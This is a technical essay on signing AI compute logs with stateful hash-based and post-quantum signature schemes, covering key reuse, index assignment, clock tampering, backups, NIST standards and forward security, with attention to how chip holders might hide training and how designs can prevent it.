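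Such rules are fair to an honest holder only if the chip generated its own key and cannot export it. A stranger who has only one signature cannot make a second, so a valid pair means that the chip signed twice or that somebody else had the key. A supplier or regulator with a secret copy of the seed could therefore frame the holder.

Design faults are harder to deal with. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had the one-millisecond flaw described earlier, the cluster would accidentally reuse a key once or twice a month, and heavy penalties would punish the holder for the manufacturer's mistake. It would be better to start by examining and replacing the chip and counting the affected period as full use, and to reserve heavier penalties for long runs of duplicates or repeated incidents.

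#### The forum's discussion of non-repudiation

Non-repudiation means that signers cannot later deny having signed something. In the Moody thread, John Mattsson quoted a Cloudflare blog post saying that the signer holding a 192-bit LMS key could make one signature valid for two messages in about 2^96 attempts. SP 800-208 says that this does not affect the schemes' formal security, since only the signer could have produced the signature. Mattsson tended to agree, because the signer remains responsible for both messages, but he asked NIST to state clearly whether the schemes offer non-repudiation. Rune Fiedler replied that cryptographers call the missing property "message-bound signatures" and that the concept seems to apply to stateful schemes too.

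This discussion assumes that the chip uses each one-time key only once. If the chip reuses a key, someone other than the signer may be able to produce a valid signature, so NIST's argument fails in the case that matters most for a compute log. A single signature that is valid for two messages is easier to handle, because a witness who kept the original checkpoint's hash can show which version came first.

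### Signatures that punish double signing

*Double-authentication-preventing signatures* (Poettering and Stebila, 2016; first presented in 2014) describes a scheme that discourages reuse by making it much more damaging. The signer signs each message together with a subject, and if they ever sign two different messages for the same subject, anyone can compute the entire private key. In a compute log, the subject would be the index and the message the checkpoint.

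They had certificate authorities in mind, the organisations that vouch for websites' public keys. A government might order an authority to issue a second, false certificate for a website. The authority could argue in court that complying would let the government's target use the two certificates to issue any others it liked.

The private key consists of two prime numbers, and the public key is their product n. The signer derives one number from the subject for each bit of the message's digest. Each number has two square roots modulo n, ignoring signs, and finding them without the primes is infeasible. The signer releases one root if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1.

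With n = 21, for example, the number 4 has the roots 2 and 5, because 5^2 = 25 leaves a remainder of 4. A second message has a different digest, so the signer must release the other root for at least one number. Anyone can then compute

gcd(21, 5 − 2) = 3

and learn that the primes are 3 and 7.

Reusing an LMS key that signs checkpoints exposes only one index. Poettering and Stebila considered building their scheme from a Merkle tree but noted that two signatures on one subject would not immediately let anyone sign arbitrary messages. They left a tree-based version as an open problem.

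This penalty suits a certificate authority, whose business depends on trust in its key. But the holder of a compute log may want its chip's key to become worthless, because one deliberate duplicate would let the holder disown every record that no witness had seen. The penalty also takes effect only if both signatures become public, so a holder can avoid it by hiding one history.

The scheme's signatures are also large and slow to make. With a 2048-bit key, a signature is 40 KiB, about 21 times the size of an LMS signature at height 25 with W = 256, and making one took about 1.5 seconds on a 2.6 GHz processor. The scheme is secure only if factoring is hard, and a quantum computer could factor efficiently with Shor's algorithm. *Short Double- and N-Times-Authentication-Preventing Signatures from ECDSA and More* describes a version with shorter signatures, based on elliptic curves, but a quantum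 computer could break that too.

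## Assigning signatures across years and devices

A chip that signs for ten years needs a rule for assigning a one-time key to each checkpoint, and the verifier needs a plan for when the chip fails. Wiggers and colleagues describe nine approaches, with examples mostly from software signing. The table applies six of them to a chip that signs one checkpoint a minute for ten years, with W = 256 and 256-bit hashes.

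| Method | What someone has to store | Signature | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index equals the checkpoint number | The counter that the chip already needs | Unchanged | None |
| Index follows the clock | The counter, a start time and a clock | Unchanged | One lost key for every minute the chip is off |
| One tree of height 25, split into sectors of 1,024 keys | 164 KB of seeds and up to 2.5 MB of public tree nodes | 1,932 bytes | The chip must build every sector before it has a public key |
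| Outside root device over lower trees of height 10 | 164 KB of seeds and 8.6 MB of signed public keys | 3,124 bytes | A second device, at least during production |
| Six public keys of height 20 from the start | Six seeds on the chip and 360 bytes at the verifier | 1,772 bytes | About 15 hours of key generation |
| A new key of height 20 every two years | One or two seeds at a time | 1,772 bytes | 2.5 hours of key generation and one signature per change |

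A design can combine these methods. Numbering by checkpoint or by clock determines which key the chip uses next, and the other four methods determine how it gets its keys.

### Numbering by checkpoint or by clock

Wiggers and colleagues suggest that a software vendor could tie each one-time key to a version number, so that version 7 always uses key 7. If a release fails after signing, the vendor has to skip that version number. The vendor can also give each major version a block of 100 keys, but must then start a new major version after 99 minor updates.

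In a log, checkpoint 442 would use index 442. This adds no overhead and lets the verifier reject any checkpoint whose number and index differ. However, it also puts the state in the signed messages, which the holder keeps. If the chip read its next number from the last checkpoint in the holder's storage, the holder could delete 60 checkpoints and make the chip reuse 60 keys. The chip therefore has to take the number from its protected counter.

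A signer can also assign keys to time windows. In Wiggers and colleagues' example, a signer divides 1,024 keys into eight groups of 128 and uses each group only during its own window. When a window closes, the signer discards that group's unused keys. If it uses all 128 keys before then, it has to wait for the next window.

Discarding each window's unused keys makes recovery simple. Suppose the signing device fails during the third window, and nobody knows whether it had used 40 keys or 90. The operator loads a backup of the private key into a new device and waits for the fourth window, whose keys are all certain to be unused. The backup is still current because it contains only the private key and the timetable, which never change, whereas a backup of a counter is out of date after the next signature.

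With shorter windows, a replacement device can start sooner. If every minute has its own key, it can start within a minute, but the signer loses a key for every minute it is off.

This scheme depends on a reliable clock. The signer may reuse a window's keys if somebody sets the clock back, and it skips keys if somebody sets the clock forward. A replacement device whose clock runs behind the old one's can also reuse keys, so Wiggers and colleagues want operators to keep a continuous record of the time on each signing device. They still require the signer to count its signatures within each window.

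In the forum thread that Moody started, Sebastien Riou proposed a time-based scheme for firmware and explained how two devices could share a time window, with one using odd indexes and the other even ones. A firmware vendor wants its devices' clocks to be accurate, but the holder of an AI chip may want the chip's clock to be wrong. A log should therefore use time only together with a counter that cannot decrease.

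### Splitting one tree into sectors

A sector is a part of a single tree with its own seed. In the eight-key tree used earlier, indexes 0 to 3 could come from seed A and indexes 4 to 7 from seed B. The roots of the two halves are nodes 2 and 3, and hashing them together gives the public root. To sign with index 2, the chip uses seed A to compute nodes 11 and 4 of the authentication path. It cannot compute node 3 without seed B, so it stores that node from the start and adds it to the path.

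The result is an ordinary LMS signature that any verifier can check. In a tree of height 25 with sectors of 1,024 keys, the chip stores 15 authentication path nodes for each sector, which take up 480 bytes and are not secret.

For a log, this arrangement has a security advantage over HSS. Once the chip has finished sector A and erased that sector's seed, a thief cannot recreate its keys. The thief also cannot attach a substitute sector, because there is no upper one-time key to sign it with. The thief would have to find a second preimage to build a substitute with the same root as the original. Because there are no upper keys, the chip also cannot reuse one.

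The main drawback is that the public root depends on every sector, so the chip has to build them all first. Ten years of per-minute checkpoints need about 5,140 sectors, but a tree of height 25 has 32,768. The chip could probably replace the unused sector roots with random values, since nobody could produce a valid signature under a random value. Key generation would then take about 13 hours at one million hashes a second, compared with 3.4 days for the full tree.

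SP 800-208 does not allow any of this, because it requires a single seed for all the private values in an LMS tree.

Wiggers and colleagues also propose giving different sectors to different devices, which can then sign under one public key without coordinating. This has little benefit for log-signing chips, because separate public keys for 100,000 chips take up only 6 MB and let the verifier see immediately which chip made each signature.

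### Outside root devices and multiple keys

An outside root device achieves much the same division within the present standard, but the signatures are 1,192 bytes longer. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an organisation that needs at most 10,000 signatures. It puts ten lower trees of 1,024 keys in one module and ten in another, so either module could produce all 10,000 signatures if the other failed.

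Wiggers and colleagues see three problems with this approach. The organisation may have to buy modules years before it needs them. Modules are expected to last five to ten years, while some keys have to last 20 or more. And if a root device signs a malicious request, an outsider gets a tree that every verifier will accept. The first two problems matter little for a log, because an AI chip is likely to wear out or become obsolete before a ten-year key expires. The third still matters, so the factory must make sure that each tree it signs came from inside the chip.

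A signer can also start with several complete keys and keep some in reserve. For firmware, this takes up scarce space in every device that checks signatures, and many devices store the public key in memory that nobody can change. A verifier of compute logs can easily store six keys per chip.

However, using several keys creates a new way to hide work. The holder could have a chip sign an hour of forbidden training with key 1, restore the chip's earlier record of the log, and have it sign an hour of permitted work with key 2. The verifier would find no reused index, even if it later obtained both histories. The verifier should therefore accept key 2 only after key 1 has signed a closing statement, and the chip itself should make the switch irreversible.

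Key rotation avoids having two active keys, since the chip generates each new key only when the old one has few signatures left. Wiggers and colleagues object that this shifts the problem to the system that tells verifiers which keys to trust. That is manageable for a log, where the verifier already keeps a registry. A more serious risk is that a thief who has the current key can name a successor that exists only in software, and then sign anything with it for years. The verifier should accept a new key only with evidence that a genuine chip generated it.

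Both methods also put more records at risk than small trees do when a key is stolen. If each key has a single seed and lasts two years, someone who steals the seed can rewrite up to two years of records.

A variant of rotation uses a tree's last one-time key to sign the root of a new tree, then includes that signature in every later one. With trees of height 20, signatures would grow from 1,772 bytes to about 9 KB by the ninth year. An HSS public key fixes the number of levels, so standard verification software would reject the longer signatures. Wiggers and colleagues conclude that this variant is not viable. A log can get the same result without lengthening its signatures by recording the new public key in one checkpoint.

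### A ten-year plan for one chip

The plan below uses HSS with an upper tree of height 15 and lower trees of height 10, which the present standard allows. At the factory, the chip generates 5,140 lower trees. An outside device signs their public keys in order and then destroys the upper key. The chip encrypts the seeds with a key that it replaces after each tree, as described earlier, so nobody can recover the seeds of finished trees. The lower trees give the chip 5,263,360 one-time keys, enough for ten years and about two days.

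Let m be the number of minutes since the verifier enrolled the chip, according to the chip's clock, and let c be the next unused index in its protected counter. Once a minute, the chip computes

i = max(c, m),

stores i + 1 in the counter, and signs the checkpoint with index i. To find the right one-time key, it divides i by 1,024. The quotient is the number of the lower tree, and the remainder is the number of the key within that tree.

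Normally c and m are equal, so the index is the log's age in minutes. If enrolment was at midnight at the start of day 0, then at 10:40 on day 694 the index is 1,000,000, and the chip uses key 576 of tree 976. After a restart, the chip waits a full minute before signing, so that repeated restarts cannot push the index ahead of the clock.

#### A week without power

If the power fails just before that checkpoint and comes back exactly a week later, the counter still holds 1,000,000, but the clock gives 1,010,080. The chip therefore moves its encryption key forward ten times, which makes the seeds of trees 976 to 985 unrecoverable, and then signs with key 416 of tree 986.

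The chip has lost 10,080 one-time keys, or 0.19% of its supply. The log can still run until its planned end date, because each key is assigned to a particular minute. If the chip numbered its signatures with the counter alone, it would still have those keys and could sign for an extra week at the end.

The match between the gap in the indexes and the reported outage is weak evidence that the chip was off, because the index and the date come from the same clock. The holder could have produced the same match by moving the clock forward a week. The verifier still needs an outside record of when checkpoints arrived, or other evidence such as power measurements.

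The chip can skip the right number of keys only if its clock keeps running without power. If the clock stops, the chip resumes with index 1,000,000 and dates its checkpoints a week too early. It reuses no keys, and the verifier can see the error as soon as a checkpoint arrives. To correct the clock, the chip could send a fresh random number to a server that the verifier trusts and ask for a signed time.

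#### A clock that goes back or forward

At 08:00 on day 833, the chip is due to use index 1,200,000. Suppose the holder sets the chip's clock back to 07:00. A chip that relied on the clock alone would return to index 1,199,940 and reuse 60 one-time keys. Under this plan, the counter is higher than the index given by the clock, so the chip signs with index 1,200,000 and continues from there at one index a minute.

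The checkpoints now have dates an hour too early for their indexes. The verifier can tell from this mismatch that the clock went back, and by how much. If the holder moves the clock back by a whole day, the old index belongs to tree 1,170, whose seed the chip has already erased, so the chip could not reuse those keys even if its counter also failed.

Moving the clock forward does more lasting damage. A jump of one year uses up 525,600 indexes, or a tenth of the supply, and correcting the clock does not restore them. The chip should refuse any jump of more than, say, an hour unless it has a signed time from the verifier's server. It also has to limit how often shorter jumps can happen, or the holder could make a one-hour jump every few minutes.

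#### A replaced board

At 02:40 on day 1,736, after 2,500,000 minutes, the board fails and the holder installs a new one with a new chip. The old chip still had 2,763,360 one-time keys, more than half its supply, and they are lost with it.

The new chip comes from the factory with its own trees and public key. The verifier closes the old chip's entry in its registry, recording the last index, 2,499,999, and the hash of the last checkpoint. It sends this hash to the new chip, which starts at index 0 and includes the hash in its first checkpoint. The hash should come from the verifier, because the holder might choose an older checkpoint and drop everything after it.

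If the chip has survived and only the board needs replacing, the chip can keep its key. The memory that holds the encrypted seeds should be in the same package as the chip, so that it stays with the chip when a technician changes the board.

### Why a log signer may not need a backup

With a backup of the remaining seeds, the replacement chip could have continued at index 2,500,001 after a minute's wait. Firmware vendors want such backups because losing the key could permanently stop their updates.

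Wiggers and colleagues describe a backup method that avoids repeating old indexes. While the root module still works, the operator makes spare lower trees and handles each one as follows:

1. The module generates the tree from a new random seed and signs its root with an unused upper key.
2. The operator exports the seed, the signature, the upper index and a hash of the seed.
3. The module deletes the seed and the tree.
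4. If all the working modules fail, the operator loads the first unused seed into a new module, generates the tree again, and deletes the seed from the backup.
5. The new module outputs the hash of the seed, so the operator can check that it loaded correctly.

A spare tree has signed nothing before the operator restores it, so the new module cannot reuse the index of an earlier signature. The method still depends on the operator deleting each seed after loading it and never copying the backup. SP 800-208 forbids the export in step 2.

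Wiggers and colleagues note that storage media degrade, and that operators have to test old backups and practise restoring them. Over 10 to 20 years, an organisation also has to train new staff and keep any one person from gradually acquiring several of the roles meant to check each other.

A log signer would gain little from this work, since the verifier can register a new public key. A backup of the seeds also preserves only the ability to sign new checkpoints, and does not recover any log entries that the dead chip had recorded.

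Backups also make it possible to clone a chip. A holder could report a working chip as dead, restore its seeds to another chip, and run both. If both chips follow the same time-based plan, then each minute they will sign different checkpoints with the same index, reusing 1,440 keys a day. The spare-tree method would prevent this reuse, but the holder would still have two chips with the same identity and could show the verifier whichever log looked better. For a log, it is safer not to back up the key, even though it will be lost if the chip fails.

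#### Keeping the record continuous

The drawback is that the record breaks if a chip fails suddenly. A chip that retires while still working can sign a closing statement that identifies its successor's public key, but a failed chip cannot. Wiggers and colleagues make the same point about key rotation, which needs at least one surviving key to authenticate the next.

The holder could reduce the delay by having each working chip record the public keys of a few spare chips in its log. The holder could then install a spare immediately after a failure, even at a site with no outside connection. The verifier would also know that the holder had not chosen the replacement afterward to fit its account of events. The spare still needs the old log's last hash, which it could receive at the next contact with the verifier.

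The new chip cannot confirm what the old one did. If the verifier visits only once a year, a holder could delete the last eight months of a log and claim the old chip failed in March. Daily reports to a witness would limit the loss to about a day of records.

#### False reports of failure

A larger risk is that the chip continues to work after the holder reports it dead. An H100 running at peak speed can perform about 6.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so about 160 of them could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a year without logging anything. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, reporting 160 dead would imply a failure rate of 1.6%, which might well pass as ordinary wear.

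The verifier should keep counting a failed chip as running at full speed until the holder hands it over. If the chip is burned or crushed beyond recognition, the verifier has to compare the cluster's failure rate with those of similar clusters and check whether failures follow suspicious activity.

Allowing backups would not remove this risk, because a holder who can restore a key to a new chip can still falsely report that the old chip is dead. A rule against backups at least ensures that the supposedly dead chip and its replacement have different keys.

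### The ban on key export and its revision

Cooper and colleagues banned key export because copying one-time keys is risky. To prepare for hardware failure, they suggest using multiple public keys or external root devices instead.

Objections began while the standard was still a draft. In December 2019, a contributor to a mailing list run by the standards consortium OASIS wrote that a wholesale ban "probably causes more problems than it solves". The contributor wanted modules to handle the state separately, with special rules for backups. Crypto4A (2020), which makes hardware security modules, told NIST that the draft should not rule out disaster recovery. It accepted that state management is difficult but argued that organisations could control it with suitable procedures. It also warned that, without archived keys, a whole hierarchy could collapse if its top module failed.

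NIST kept the ban in the final version but later reopened the question. *Managing state and backups in stateful hash-based signature schemes* (Wiggers, 2024) records a discussion meeting that NIST held in March 2024, where Wiggers presented an early draft of what became the guidance on state and backups. That November, *Stateful HBS Backups* (Kelsey, 2024) outlined NIST's plan for a revision.

Jim Goodman of Crypto4A, a co-author of the same guidance, replied in the Moody thread that one of the schemes in Kelsey's talk appeared to be the sector method his company had used since 2018 to protect its own modules. He said it would need only three changes to the standard:

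- a common format for exported keys that includes the stored tree nodes;
- permission for different sectors of one tree to have different seeds;
- a looser ban on export.

Goodman would also allow a module to derive the sector seeds from one master seed, provided it then destroyed the master. Andrey Jivsov preferred to keep a single root seed because it would be easier to manage than many. For a compute log, destroying the master is essential, because anyone who later obtained it could recreate the keys of every finished sector.

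In December 2025, Wheeler (2025), in *Status of XMSS Test Vectors and support for BC/DR*, told NIST that he had used XMSS in several projects since 2021 and needed to plan for production keys in 2026. He considered multi-tree keys a poor fit for embedded systems because they take more computation to verify. Hamilton Silberg of NIST replied that the revision would introduce a method for "provisioning" part of a tree, so that modules could safely transfer portions of a key without several layers of trees. NIST aimed to publish a white paper in early 2026, collect comments and then turn it into a revised standard.

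NIST staff were due to present their plans and a timetable in April 2026 at the conference announced by ICMC. NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS* page, last updated in April 2025, says only that the revision is under way. As of early December 2026, neither the white paper nor a draft of the revised standard appears to be public.

Log designers would benefit more if NIST allowed separate seeds within one tree than if it allowed key export. With separate seeds, a chip could generate all its sectors internally, export none, and erase each seed after use. It would have no upper key to protect, and each signature would be 1,932 bytes instead of 3,124. Until NIST allows this, a chip that must conform to the standard can get most of the same protection from HSS with an external root device.

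## Comparison with other ways to sign a log

The case for signing a compute log with LMS or XMSS rests on five claims:

- the signatures must resist quantum computers;
- they must be small;
- their security must depend on as few assumptions as possible;
- old records must survive the theft of the chip's key;
- the chip can keep its state correct.

Rival schemes meet several of these needs without one-time keys. For some logs, even an elliptic-curve signature may be enough.

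### Two schemes that need no counter

In August 2024, NIST published two quantum-resistant signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, that don't require the signer to keep a record of what it has signed. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, like LMS and XMSS, uses only hash functions. NIST lets US agencies choose among these two standards, the stateful schemes, and older schemes such as elliptic-curve signatures.

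SLH-DSA needs no counter because it uses few-time keys, each of which can safely sign several messages. The signer hashes the checkpoint with a randomizer. Part of the digest selects a few-time key from a very large set, and the rest selects which of that key's secrets to reveal. One-time keys and hash trees like those in XMSS connect the few-time key to the public root. Two checkpoints may select the same few-time key by chance, but this does little harm because each signature reveals so few of the key's secrets.

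The table compares the schemes when each signs one checkpoint a minute. Figures for the stateless schemes come from Kao, Regenscheid's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (2026), and Open Quantum Safe, a project that develops quantum-resistant software.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Five years of signatures | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.17 GB | No practical limit |
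| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 6.4 GB | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 8.7 GB | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 12.2 GB | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 20.7 GB | 2^64 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | 78 GB | 2^64 |
| LMS, height 25, W = 256 | 56 bytes | 1,932 bytes | 5.1 GB | 2^25 |
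| HSS, height 15 over height 10, W = 256 | 60 bytes | 3,124 bytes | 8.2 GB | 2^25 |

A single LMS tree has the shortest signatures of the quantum-resistant schemes compared here, but signature size matters little for a compute log. Even the 78 GB of signatures from SLH-DSA-256s would be about a twentieth of the 1.6 TB that five years of kernel descriptions would take. The HSS key recommended earlier also loses most of the size advantage, since its signatures are longer than ML-DSA-44's and only 6% shorter than ML-DSA-65's.

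Signing speed doesn't rule out the stateless schemes either. Kao lists about 5,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second on one server core and about five for SLH-DSA-128s. *Smaller SLH-DSA* (Dang, 2025) gives 2.2 million hashes for an SLH-DSA-128s signature. A security block that computes one million hashes a second would need 2.2 seconds per signature, or about 4% of its time if it signs once a minute. LMS needs about a tenth of a second on the same block, so it still suits a signer with very little power or one that signs every second.

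Verification also takes little compute. At Kao's rate of 12,000 verifications a second, an inspector could check five years of ML-DSA-65 signatures from one chip in under four minutes. Kao's figure of 200 a second for SLH-DSA-128s looks too low, because verification takes about a thousandth as many hashes as signing. A core that can make five signatures a second should be able to verify thousands.

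### NIST's smaller SLH-DSA sets

Much of an SLH-DSA signature's size comes from allowing 2^64 signatures per key, more than any log could use. In April 2026, *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (SP 800-230; Moody and Dang, 2026) proposed six parameter sets with smaller signatures and a strict limit of 2^24 signatures per key, which would last about 32 years at one checkpoint a minute. The sets cover three security levels, with two hash functions at each. NIST took comments until 12 June, and *RecHash* (Lizama-Pérez, 2026) still listed the document as a draft on 28 October.

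The new parameter sets make signatures shorter and verification faster but signing much slower. Fluhrer (2026), in *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets*, showed that a signer can avoid much of the signing work by storing some nodes of its tree, which takes 4 to 8 KB. The times below use his hash counts and the same security block.

| Hash length | Signature | Signing from scratch | Signing with stored nodes |
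|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3,856 bytes | 24 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 192 bits | 7,752 bytes | 34 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 256 bits | 14,944 bytes | 39 minutes | 20 minutes |

The key has enough signatures for 32 years of per-minute checkpoints, but this block is too slow to sign every minute, though it could sign every hour. To sign every minute with the smallest set, it would have to compute more than five million hashes a second and do almost nothing else.

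NIST also considered a parameter set that would suit a log better. Dang lists it with a limit of 2^30 signatures and 4,464 bytes per signature. Signing takes about 2.1 million hashes, or two seconds on the same block. NIST did not plan to standardise it, partly to keep the number of sets small, and asked whether many users needed it. NIST intended the new sets for certificates, software and firmware, whose signers can wait longer than a chip with a deadline every minute.

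The limit of 2^24 is much more forgiving than the limit on an LMS key. In the smallest set, the tree contains 2^22 few-time keys, and each of those has six small trees of 2^24 secrets. A signature reveals one secret from each of the six. After 2^24 signatures, the average few-time key has signed four times. To forge a signature, an attacker needs a digest that selects an already revealed secret in all six small trees. If every few-time key had signed exactly four times, the chance for a random digest would be

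(4 / 2^24)^6 = 2^−132.

Some keys sign more often than others, which raises the chance to about 2^−128. Dang calculates that a signer could exceed the limit more than ninefold before security fell to 112 bits. By contrast, an attacker may need fewer than 2^40 attempts to forge a signature after one reuse of an LMS one-time key.

This tolerance makes the signature larger. The few-time key, needed because there is no counter, accounts for 2,400 of the 3,856 bytes.

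Moody and Dang do not approve the new parameter sets for general use, and they require users to make sure that no key exceeds its signature limit. Slow signing makes this easier, because at five minutes per signature a key would take about 160 years to reach its limit. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) points out that storing nodes raises the maximum signing speed, so a designer has to allow for stored nodes when checking the limit.

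### How much the assumptions matter

LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA all remain secure as long as their hash function does. ML-DSA also needs its lattice problems to stay hard, and cryptographers have studied those for less time than hash functions. If somebody discovered in 2034 how to solve them quickly, a holder could rewrite a log signed with ML-DSA in 2027, just as it could rewrite an elliptic-curve log with a quantum computer.

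Governments take this difference seriously but don't treat it as decisive. Ericsson notes that the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list requires the highest security level for ML-DSA but accepts every standard parameter set of the hash-based schemes it covers. Some European agencies require users to combine ML-DSA with a conventional signature during the transition, while no government asks for this with SLH-DSA. Ericsson also argues that signatures often need to stay secure for less time than encryption. That is true of a login, but not of a compute log that has to stay credible for ten years.

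A preference for minimal assumptions is therefore a reason to choose hash-based signatures over ML-DSA, but not to choose LMS over SLH-DSA.

### What happens when the counter fails

ML-DSA and SLH-DSA do not stop the chip's holder from rewinding it and having it sign a second history, so a designer using either scheme still needs a protected record of the latest checkpoint. The designer can also number the checkpoints, so two different checkpoints with the same number would reveal a rollback, as a repeated LMS index would.

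The stateless schemes do prevent the other harm, where two signatures from one key help an attacker forge a third. ML-DSA derives the secret value behind each signature from the private key and the message, so a chip that returns to an old state does not repeat that value for a different checkpoint. With SLH-DSA, rewinding a chip by an hour uses 60 more of the 2^64 signatures allowed per key. If the counter fails under either scheme, the holder can choose between histories that the chip measured but cannot invent one.

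SLH-DSA is vulnerable to a kind of fault that a single LMS tree avoids. Its one-time keys sign the same values repeatedly, so an attacker who corrupts one of those values during signing can make a key sign two different values. The attack by Boy and colleagues described earlier worked this way. In a single LMS tree, each one-time key signs only a checkpoint, and the chip has already advanced its counter past that key.

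Wiggers and colleagues advise using stateless schemes. They accept a stateful scheme only when the stateless alternatives are too slow or too large, including in implementation size, and the operator has very tight control of the signing environment. Ericsson also wants NIST to recommend stateless signatures in general.

A compute log with a checkpoint every minute does not clearly meet either condition. A data centre can store the longer signatures, and a modest security block can make them in time. The chip is also in the holder's building, so tight control depends entirely on the hardware. If a design split the signing among thousands of small blocks, each block might be too small for ML-DSA or too slow for SLH-DSA, but each would then need its own reliable counter.

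### Forward security from periodic keys

An ordinary ML-DSA or SLH-DSA key gives no forward security, because a thief can use it to sign a checkpoint with any date. A chip can fix this by changing keys at regular intervals. With daily keys, it would do the following at midnight:

1. Generate a new key pair for the coming day.
2. Use the old key to sign the new public key together with the hash of the latest checkpoint.
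3. Store the new private key and the signed handover.
4. Erase the old private key.

The verifier registers only the first public key and follows the handovers. A thief who breaks in on day 900 finds that day's key. To rewrite day 214, the thief would need that day's key or an earlier one to sign a false successor, but the chip has erased them all. The break-in puts at most one day of past records at risk, compared with 17 hours for HSS with lower trees of height 10.

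With ML-DSA-65, daily key changes would add only about 19 MB to the log over ten years, because each handover contains a public key and a signature that together take 5,261 bytes. To reduce exposure further, a chip could put the next public key in every checkpoint and erase its private key after each signature. One signature would then cover both the checkpoint and the handover. Each checkpoint would need 5,261 bytes instead of 3,309, and a thief could not re-sign any completed checkpoint.

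The chip should store the new key before it erases the old one. If it erased the old key first, a power cut before it stored the new one would leave it with no key that the verifier accepts. A holder who wanted to end the log could try to cause such a power cut. If the chip stores the new key first and the power fails before it erases the old one, it can finish the erasure when it restarts.

A Merkle tree over the daily public keys removes the need for an unbroken chain. The chip generates 3,652 ML-DSA key pairs at the factory, enough for ten years, and publishes the root of a tree of height 12. Each day's public key comes with a 384-byte path. If the chip loses one key, it can continue with the next. It stores 117 KB of seeds, which it can protect with a changing encryption key like the one described for HSS.

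| | ML-DSA-65 keys under a Merkle tree, one a day | One-time keys in HSS, with an outside root device |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 3,309 bytes | 3,124 bytes |
| Keys to prepare for ten years | 3,652 key pairs | 5,140 trees of 1,024 one-time keys |
| Past records at risk after a theft | Up to 24 hours | Up to 17 hours |
| Effect of signing twice after a rollback | A second history | A second history and possible forgeries |
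| If the chip signs more often than planned | Nothing runs out | It uses up trees early |
| Security depends on | Lattices and a hash function | A hash function |

ML-DSA also requires less work at the factory. Measurements by Yavuz and Behnia suggest that generating a key pair for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, takes about 0.4 million processor cycles. A desktop processor could therefore generate all 3,652 key pairs in about half a second. A small security block would take much longer, but probably still far less than the nearly 13 hours it would need for the HSS trees.

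Yavuz and Behnia's design, FROG, also gets forward security from fresh Dilithium keys but is much larger. Each FROG signature is 13,624 bytes because it includes two signatures and four public keys, and the private key is 634 KB. They call these sizes competitive with XMSS^MT, citing a twelve-layer version with signatures of 27,688 bytes. A log needs far fewer signatures than that version allows, and XMSS^MT with two layers of height 20 has signatures of 5,605 bytes. Most of FROG's extra data lets a verifier check any signature in isolation. A log's verifier doesn't need this, because it reads the checkpoints in order and can collect the handovers as it goes.

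A chip that changes keys still has to keep state, and anyone who could read an old copy of its memory would find the keys it has since erased. But if the chip itself returns to an earlier state and signs twice with the same ML-DSA key, the two signatures do not help anyone forge a third.

The same method works with SLH-DSA, whose public keys are only 32 bytes. A chip with daily SLH-DSA-128s keys would have forward security and depend only on a hash function, and a rollback would not enable forgeries. It would need about two and a half times as much signature storage as HSS and twenty times as much hashing as a single LMS tree.

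### Elliptic-curve signatures with outside witnesses

A log may not need quantum-resistant signatures if other parties record its checkpoints early enough. In the earlier example, a holder uses a quantum computer in 2035 to sign a new version of a 2027 log. If the chip had sent the hash of each day's last checkpoint to several independent witnesses in 2027, the new version would not match the hashes they had kept.

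The deposits take little space. A hash is 32 bytes, so 100,000 chips would produce 3.2 MB a day. The data centre could also combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and send only the root. A path of 17 hashes would then connect any chip's checkpoint to the root.

The protection depends on several conditions:

- The witnesses must receive the hash before anyone has a suitable quantum computer, including one that its owner keeps secret.
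- The hash must cover the signature as well as the checkpoint, or the witness must check the signature on arrival. Otherwise the holder could deposit the hash of a false, unsigned checkpoint in 2027 and forge its signature in 2035.
- The witnesses must be able to prove when they received the hash. If a witness dates its records with an elliptic-curve signature, a quantum computer can forge that too.
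- At least one witness whom both sides trust must keep its records for as long as anyone may want to check the log.
- The hash function must stay secure, as it must for LMS.

A witness can meet the third condition with a quantum-resistant signature of its own. The witness signs once a day on a guarded machine, much like a firmware vendor, so LMS would suit it better than it suits the chip. But ten years of daily SLH-DSA-128s signatures take only 29 MB, so even the witness has little reason to keep the counter that LMS requires.

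Early deposits protect old records, but they do not protect new ones if a chip is still using elliptic-curve signatures when quantum computers can break them. Anyone with such a computer and the chip's public key could then forge new checkpoints. Regenscheid reports that NIST has proposed to deprecate elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A chip made in 2027 and replaced after three years would stop signing at about the first date, while one used for ten years would still be signing after the second.

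The case for quantum-resistant signatures is therefore strongest for chips with long lives and for logs that stay with the holder until an incident. It is weak for a chip that retires in three years and reports to witnesses every day. Even then, ML-DSA takes only a few gigabytes more per chip than elliptic curves, so elliptic curves make most sense for existing chips that support no other signature scheme.

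### Audit evidence for regulated AI

Kao studied how to protect records that hospitals, drug companies and banks keep of their AI jobs, often for ten years or more. Each record includes a signature and hashes of the model, code, input and output. A prototype signs about 35,000 records a second with Ed25519 on one core. Kao calls the risk of later quantum forgery "harvest-now, forge-later".

Kao proposes three ways to move such a log to quantum-resistant signatures:

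- **Two signatures.** The system adds a quantum-resistant signature to every new record and keeps the old kind too. An attacker has to break both.
- **Signing again.** A trusted device signs each old record with a quantum-resistant key.
- **Anchoring.** The device builds Merkle trees over old records and signs only the roots. With 4,096 records per tree, 100 million records need about 24,400 signatures, which takes ML-DSA-65 about five seconds.

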